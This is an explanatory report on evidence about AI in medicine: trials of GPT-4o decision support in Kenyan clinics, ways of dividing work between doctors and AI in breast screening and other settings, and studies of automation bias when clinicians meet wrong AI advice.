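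Doctors can work with software more easily on this task than on a difficult diagnosis, because they don't have to weigh two competing explanations of an illness. The software points out a spot the doctor may have missed, and the doctor can immediately move the camera closer and judge whether it is a polyp. But a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean better health, because many of the extra polyps are small and would never have caused harm, and removing them carries some risk. Researchers would have to follow large numbers of patients for years to learn how many cancers the software prevents.

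### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The most informative trial of an LLM in everyday care took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care because the country has few doctors.

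The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI assistance (52) or without it (51) throughout the trial. If they had randomised patients instead, each officer would have used AI for some patients and not others, and might have applied what they learned from the AI to both. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the patients did not know which group their officer was in.

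The software, AI Consult, automatically sent the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. It then displayed advice with a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue or red for a critical one. The officer could follow the advice, adapt it or ignore it. Nobody had to write a prompt, which avoided one possible weakness of the US trial.

A panel of six family doctors used the notes from 2,000 visits to rate the quality of care. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. An earlier study of a nearly identical tool at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and also found better care with AI. *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool also made 13% fewer treatment errors.

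These ratings are good evidence that AI improved officers' notes, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did. Officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, and notes written with AI were more complete, which makes the same decision easier to defend. When the researchers looked at specific decisions, they found little change. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children, or to start treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements.

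AI appeared to reduce antibiotic costs by about 15 US cents per patient. That is more than the 4 cents per patient Penda paid to run the LLM, though the 4 cents excludes the cost of the surrounding software. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and officers may simply have chosen cheaper antibiotics.

### How the officers responded to red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, together about 92%. It rated 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as clearly unsafe and inappropriate.

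Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases, or 71.6%. At least 521 of those were cases where officers followed the advice only partly or not at all, since they fully followed it in only 195. So the main problem was under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct automated advice.

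Officers in these clinics left good advice unused, even when the software had marked the problem as critical. This was more common than accepting the software's mistakes, which is the usual worry about AI assistance. It may be part of the reason why patients' health improved so little, if at all. Human checks in general can block good advice as well as bad. Complete freedom to ignore the software let officers reject the 4% or so of advice that was unsafe, but the panel's judgments suggest that this freedom also had a substantial downside.

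How much this harmed patients is uncertain. The panel judged the responses from records, while the officer had the patient in the room. An officer might have skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, without recording why. A response that the panel considered unjustified also did not necessarily harm anyone. And the review covered only red alerts, so it missed any serious problems that the software had marked green.

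### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and panel members who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

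Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were slightly higher with AI. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI and, for an outcome this rare, amounts to roughly 23% fewer failures.

The result reversed when Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, most likely because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the clinics where many patients saw an officer with AI also had sicker patients, or patients who were more likely to return, the group with AI would have more failures even if AI was helping.

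In a made-up example, clinic A has four times the failure rate of clinic B, and AI reduces failures by a quarter in both.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Patients with AI do better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of them attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjustment corrects for it by comparing patients within the same clinic. Differences between individual officers could have a similar effect. Each officer had only about two treatment failures on average, so a few officers with unusually many could shift the raw totals.

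The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it does not prove that AI helped. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. When the researchers also adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and diagnosis and the officers' experience, the odds ratio was 0.72, and the interval still included 1. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

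### Why better decisions may not improve health

The researchers' best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate was a lot to expect from software whose advice clinicians can ignore, and a trial of this size could easily miss a one-quarter reduction.

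There was also limited room for improvement, because about 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses get better without the right treatment. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so AI might help more in clinics with less supervision. Officers in the same clinic could discuss cases, so some of the AI's advice may have reached the comparison group. Even if AI had led to more diagnoses of high blood pressure, most of the benefit would not have appeared within two weeks.

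The evidence on safety has similar limits. Fourteen patients in the group with AI went to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. That makes a large increase in serious harm unlikely in clinics like these. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial could not detect rare harms and does not show that care with AI was equally safe. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. However, the expert panel was independent, and OpenAI had no role in the study's design or analysis.

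The trial used GPT-4o, so it also cannot show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would achieve. A better model might give fewer unsafe recommendations, but about 92% of the reviewed advice was already acceptable, and officers fully followed less than a fifth of it. Getting them to act on good advice may therefore improve care more than making the advice slightly better. Turning better decisions into measurable benefits for patients is "much more challenging", according to Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, quoted by the medical reference service Epocrates. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths, and they decided not to extend the trial.

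## How can the work be divided between AI and doctors?

In the Kenyan trial, a clinical officer saw every patient and could ignore the software. Other arrangements give the AI more of the work. The table lists five, from most human involvement to least. The order in which the doctor and the AI see a case affects safety because it changes which mistakes someone can still catch.

| Arrangement | Who sees what first | Error most likely to get through |
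|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | A doctor and the AI each read the scan, and a human panel settles disagreements | Disease that both miss, or that only the AI flags and the panel dismisses |
| Independent opinions | Doctor and AI each commit to an answer, then the doctor compares the two | A mistake that both make, or a correct AI answer that the doctor rejects |
| Triage | The AI scores the case, and the score decides how many doctors read it | Disease in a case with a low score |
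| Intake with sign-off | The AI questions the patient, then a doctor reviews its summary and plan | A fact that the AI never asked about or left out |
| Autonomous results | The AI alone handles a narrow class of cases, and doctors see the rest | Disease in a patient whom the AI clears |

Much of the evidence comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). A programme can therefore give one reading to AI and still have a person look at every woman's images.

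### AI as a second reader

In the UK, the second reader may or may not know what the first one decided, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. Some cases then go to an arbitration panel, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Depending on local rules, the panel reviews either the cases where the readers disagree or all cases where at least one reader wants a recall.

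In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader. They used past mammograms from two National Health Service (NHS) screening services, so no woman's care depended on the results. They knew from 39 months of follow-up which women had cancer. Pairs of readers arbitrated the cases again, seeing the first reader's opinion alongside the AI's output and the areas it had highlighted. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), who work for Google, report the main results for 45,602 women. The arrangement with AI was non-inferior to two human readers, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity were not worse by more than a margin set in advance. It would need about 46% fewer human readings. The time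 saved would be smaller, at 36% to 44%, because arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading.

The panels rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling a woman with cancer. In most of these cases, doctors had originally found the cancer only between screening rounds or at the next round. The signs may have been too faint at the time for a careful reader to justify a recall. Still, the panels lost some of the AI's benefit, as the Kenyan officers did when they ignored good advice.

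In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one of the two human readers with AI raised cancer detection from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000 women before any panel had reviewed the cases. It also led to 60% more arbitration readings. However, the two human readers had caught 40 cancers that one human and the AI together missed.

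A more cautious option is to keep both human readers and add the AI as an extra reader that can prompt another review but can't remove one. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, known as the GEMINI study, the AI flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4%, for additional review. Senior readers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. That is about 122 extra reviews for each cancer found, though most took no longer than a routine reading. The human check worked well partly because the readers could look at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not take into account. They dismissed over half of the flags after doing so.

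### Independent opinions and the order of advice

The doctor and the AI give independent opinions only if each answers before seeing the other's answer. Everett and colleagues set out to build a tool that works this way by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions. They tested it with 70 US doctors between December 2024 and January 2025, using the same written cases as Goh and colleagues' earlier GPT-4 trial.

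In one group, 27 doctors gave the AI the case and saw its analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors wrote their own answers first and then pasted them into the AI with the case. For both groups, the software could then produce a synthesis, a table comparing the doctor's diagnoses with its own and giving a critique of each. The doctors could discuss the case with the AI before submitting a final answer.

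| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis after answering | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but with either figure, the AI's score did not differ significantly from that of the doctors who used it. The order of advice made no clear difference to the overall score. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored an estimated 3 points higher, with a confidence interval from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

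This trial can't establish that separate assessments followed by a synthesis work best, because both groups had access to the synthesis and no group used the same AI without it. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial, in which GPT-4 hardly raised doctors' scores. But the doctors in the earlier trial were different and had much less practice with AI. About 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial.

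Also, the 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's analysis, not from a separate control group, so some of their improvement could come simply from reconsidering the case. After consulting the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The most useful finding is that the AI's diagnoses were less independent when it saw the doctor's answers. When it received those answers along with the case, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though its instructions were to analyse the case first. When it received only the case, its list fully matched a doctor's list 3% of the time. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, using 58 case records from only two of the written cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the size of the difference makes chance an unlikely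 explanation.

If the emergency doctor types "probably pneumonia" when describing the woman with the cough, the AI's agreement is weaker support than it seems. Heart failure may be missing from its list because the doctor didn't mention it. Hospitals could avoid this by running the AI on the notes without the doctor's diagnosis and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to an answer. Neither group in the trial worked this way. One group of doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and the other group's answers influenced the AI.

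### Triage in the MASAI trial

In triage, the AI analyzes each case first, and the result determines how much human attention the case gets. The main evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had their mammograms read with help from an AI system called Transpara, and the other half had theirs read by two radiologists, as usual.

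Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, and Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked:

1. Transpara gave each set of images a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Images with a score from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. About 7% of women had a score of 10. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.
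3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist had looked at the images without them.
4. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of images as "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or referred a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

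| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial tested the AI's scores and its marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

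The radiologists' freedom to reject the AI's output was important because they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group. In the safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. If the software had automatically recalled everyone in the group, another 301 women would have had further tests. A few of them may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the safety analysis could not show this.

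Triage leaves women with low scores less protected. Only one radiologist reads their images, and that radiologist knows the AI gave a low score. Lång and colleagues chose to show radiologists the scores because they expected low scores to reduce recalls of healthy women and high scores to reduce missed cancers. But seeing a low score could also make a radiologist less attentive to the rare cancer in that group. Among 30,464 women in the safety analysis with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 women. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI as they get used to it.

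According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided this influence by not showing radiologists the AI's results while they were reading. Any case above a set score went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues note that in ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study, one radiologist with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. They suggest that the increase may have been larger in MASAI because its radiologists saw the AI's findings while reading. But the studies also used different software, so this comparison doesn't settle whether radiologists should see the score.

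### Did MASAI reduce missed cancers?

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after the screening, while others were already visible on the mammogram. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so their number was the trial's main outcome.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call screening with AI non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly could. This is a good result for a method that saves so much reading,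 but it doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten even if AI made no difference.

Some reports present the reduction as established. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* does so in its headline, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI "reduces" diagnoses in the following years by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports 12% fewer interval cancers. Neither ecancer nor the university mentions that the difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, correctly describes the fall as nonsignificant.

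The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but some of it may come from finding cancers that didn't need treatment. With AI, radiologists found 338 of the 420 known cancers at screening, compared with 262 of 355 without it. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped, since many would have kept growing. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. This is called overdiagnosis, and it raises measured sensitivity just as a useful diagnosis does.

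The types of additional cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were not invasive, but the trial found no increase in the low-grade kind that is most likely to stay harmless. Results from later screening rounds would give a better idea of how many of the additional cancers mattered.

The MASAI trial supports using this triage system in programmes like Sweden's, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to do so. The trial is weaker evidence for other places because radiologists at a single centre, most of them experienced, read all the images, and it used one version of the software and one model of X-ray machine.

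### Algorithms that decide when to ask a doctor

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A deferral algorithm goes further by selecting which cases the AI can decide alone and which to leave to a clinician. The best-known example is CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

CoDoC decides whether to accept an AI's answer or leave the case to a clinician, without examining the images itself. It learns from past cases for which it has the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians were more reliable. Suppose clinicians were right more often when the AI's score was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the AI was right more often outside that range. CoDoC would then accept the AI's answer for a new patient with a score of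 0.05 and leave a patient with a score of 0.5 to a clinician. Developers can move these boundaries by changing how heavily a missed disease counts compared with a false alarm.

On past mammograms from the UK, giving clinicians only the difficult cases would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and would have reduced clinicians' work by 66%. These figures come from a simulation that used clinicians' recorded opinions. Clinicians might read the mammograms differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases.

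Deferral can help a doctor and an AI do better together than either would alone, because it uses their different strengths without requiring the doctor to spot the AI's errors. It depends on the AI's score being a good sign of when the AI is wrong. If the AI is confidently wrong, the case never reaches a clinician. The score boundaries for deferral can also become outdated when the scanner, the patients or the software change. Xi and Golden report that when Google ran its mammography AI at 12 London screening sites, without affecting care, the current images differed from the historical ones. The researchers had to monitor how many women the AI would recall and adjust its thresholds accordingly.

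Developers can also train the AI to suit the doctors who will use it. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers measured where pathologists made mistakes when looking for breast cancer in lymph node tissue. The researchers then trained a model to do best on those cases and to identify when a pathologist's input was needed.

### AI intake with a doctor's sign-off

An AI can also talk to the patient before a doctor does. Google's research system AMIE is an LLM built for medical conversations. In 2025, Google researchers described a version that questions the patient by text but may not give the patient a diagnosis or individual medical advice. It then writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor reviews and edits these when convenient, and none of this reaches the patient until the doctor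 approves it. The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the doctor doesn't have to be present during the conversation.

Researchers tested AMIE in 60 simulated consultations, with actors playing the patients. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did the same intake under the same restrictions, interviewing patients by text without giving any advice, and other doctors reviewed their work. Evaluators rated AMIE's history-taking, summaries and proposed plans more highly than the clinicians'. Reviewing AMIE's work also took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research. However, clinicians don't normally work under these restrictions and had little chance to get used to them, so the comparison probably understates how well they would do in their usual work.

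This arrangement is assistive, but the doctor knows about the patient only from the AI's account. If the woman with the cough forgets to mention her warfarin, the reviewing doctor won't learn of it either. A doctor who meets her might notice a bruise or find the tablets in her bag. If the reviewing doctor could read the full conversation, they could see anything AMIE left out of its summary, but not what it never asked about.

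### Autonomous results for eye disease

The best-established autonomous use of AI is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports within minutes whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Autonomous prescribing goes further because the software selects a treatment instead of only reporting a test result.

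The trial behind the 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software therefore missed about one in eight people who had diabetic retinopathy at the level it was meant to detect. Regular screening gives the software another chance to find the disease if the patient comes back.

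ACCESS, a small US trial published by Risa Wolf and colleagues in 2024, shows why this may still be worthwhile. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an autonomous AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had the examination, but only 22% of the other group had one within six months. For many of these patients, the realistic alternative to the AI was no examination. The trial measured eye examinations and follow-up, and it was too small and short to show whether fewer patients lost their sight.

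The authorisation of IDx-DR was deliberately narrow, covering only adults not already diagnosed with retinopathy. A negative result does not rule out other eye diseases, such as glaucoma. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, a specialist needs to examine the patient.

### Normal mammograms, chest X-rays and skin lesions

Breast screening may be the next area where AI handles some cases alone. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a European safety certification for software that can close a screening case without a radiologist looking at it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls this the world's first such clearance. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that the software may report only mammograms it classes as clearly normal, and that at least one radiologist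 reads each of the others. A monitoring system checks the software and the X-ray machines at each site. PharmaShots' *Vara Gains CE Certification for Autonomous Breast Cancer Screening AI* reports that radiologists go back to reading every mammogram if performance moves outside set limits, and that use in each country still depends on national guidelines.

The evidence cited for Vara's software is PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar number of recalls. PRAIM wasn't randomised, and radiologists still read the images that the software had classed as normal. It is good evidence that the software helps radiologists, but only indirect evidence about what would happen if they stopped reading those images.

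Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays has had European clearance for longer. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, a 2022 news report, describes Oxipit's tool ChestLink, which issues reports on X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and sends the rest to a radiologist. Calling a chest X-ray normal is harder than calling a mammogram normal, because it means ruling out many diseases, not just one.

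The NHS has chosen to use AI to assist radiologists with chest X-rays. In June 2026, the UK government announced that every NHS trust in England would have AI for reading these X-rays by 2029, up from about half at the time. *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the announcement, describes the software as a second pair of eyes for radiologists. It also claims that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". As worded, this compares an average with a figure for the most complex cases, so it doesn't show that AI halved the waiting time.

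Sakshi's *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!* reports that AI had helped to assess 62,661 chest X-rays at Kettering General Hospital, where the trust insists that clinicians review every image and make the final decision. Quinn's *AI rollout in NHS to increase* quotes the president of the Royal College of Radiologists, who also wants AI to support doctors' judgement, not replace it.

The NHS has gone further with skin lesions. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of moles and other lesions in patients whose family doctor has referred them urgently for possible skin cancer. Where a hospital uses DERM autonomously, a patient whose lesion it classes as harmless can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photograph. In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies,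 recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. The gaps it identified include evidence on DERM's accuracy in people with black or brown skin, because the existing studies included few of them. DERM assesses only the lesions that someone photographs, so a person still has to examine the rest of the skin to find a melanoma elsewhere on the body.

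## Why do doctors miss errors that AI makes?

Most of these arrangements rely on a doctor to notice when the AI is wrong. In several experiments, researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong AI output, and many accepted it, including some with long experience or training in AI. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to agree with software too readily.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following wrong AI advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error as failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. A doctor makes a commission error by accepting an LLM's suggestion that the woman with the cough has pneumonia, even though her swollen ankles point to heart failure. If the ordering software shows no warning about clarithromycin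 because nobody recorded her warfarin, a doctor who takes this to mean the drug is safe makes an omission error.

Even an unbiased doctor can miss an AI's mistake if they lack the relevant knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of Cogan syndrome can't tell that an LLM has overlooked it, however carefully they read the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at the biases have had inconsistent benefits.

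### Wrong advice on scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. They also saw a category that they believed came from AI, although the experiment did not use a real AI system. That category was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the number of radiologists at each level of experience.

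| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between scores with right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm of wrong ones, because it also includes the benefit of right ones. The study can't separate the two because the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists read without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If an inexperienced reader would have scored 60% alone, for example, wrong suggestions lowered that score by 40 points, not 60. A wrong category also does not always change a patient's care, because some neighbouring categories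 lead to the same next step.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. The very experienced readers may have resisted the AI's errors better than Dratsch's radiologists did because they could look at the marked artery and recognise a harmless variation, whereas choosing between BI-RADS categories depends more on judgement.

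### When the AI misses a cancer

Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to question the AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied these errors in ten NHS breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, first on their own and then with a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 of its false alarms.

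AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is stronger evidence of harm than Dratsch's experiment because it compares the same readers with and without AI.

However, the readers did better with AI on the false alarms, clearing 39% of these healthy women with it and 21% without it. One healthy woman's mammogram had three AI marks, all with low suspicion scores. Two of the ten readers flagged something on it with AI, compared with six without. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. Because every reader worked without AI first, the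 study can't fully separate the effect of the software from other changes between rounds.

Either way, the result is a problem for the safety argument, because the readers could reject a mark they disagreed with but overlooked many cancers they had been able to find on their own.

### Planted errors in an LLM's advice

Ihsan Qazi's team in Lahore, which also ran the Pakistani GPT-4o trial described earlier, conducted the main trial with an LLM between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported the trial, which was later published in *NEJM AI*. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on how LLMs work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations for each case, and about 70% of them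 did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The researchers planted errors in the recommendations that 22 of the doctors received for three of the six cases. The other 22 doctors received recommendations without planted errors. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

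Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 18.9 in the published version, 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% without it. Some doctors never consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

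The comparison group in this trial had good AI advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice made doctors worse than they would have been without AI. In the same team's earlier trial, doctors without an LLM scored far lower than either group did here. The two trials may have used different cases, so their scores are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

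In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result may reflect the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than anything specific to automation. A doctor who reads a wrong laboratory result or gets bad advice from a colleague will also make more mistakes. To test whether it matters that the advice comes from AI, researchers would need a comparison group that receives the same flawed recommendations but believes they come from a human doctor.

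| Comparison group | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Error-free AI advice (used in the trial) | How much doctors lose when the AI's advice is wrong instead of right |
| No advice | Whether flawed AI advice makes doctors worse than working alone |
| The same flawed advice, attributed to a human | Whether doctors are more easily misled by a machine |

Doctors may also miss errors in a colleague's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If doctors trust colleagues as much as AI, teaching them to distrust AI addresses only part of the problem. They may need better ways to check advice from any source.

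Evidence also suggests that wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

### Why doctors go along with the AI

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. People who had it missed events that it failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted them. These experiments and the medical studies suggest several mechanisms, which probably work together.

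Anchoring means starting from a suggested answer and adjusting too little when the evidence points elsewhere. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study fit this description, since their ratings moved towards the AI's false alarms. But if a tool is right nine times out of ten, it is reasonable for an unsure doctor to move towards its answer. The bias lies in not looking hard enough for signs that the tool is wrong in this case.

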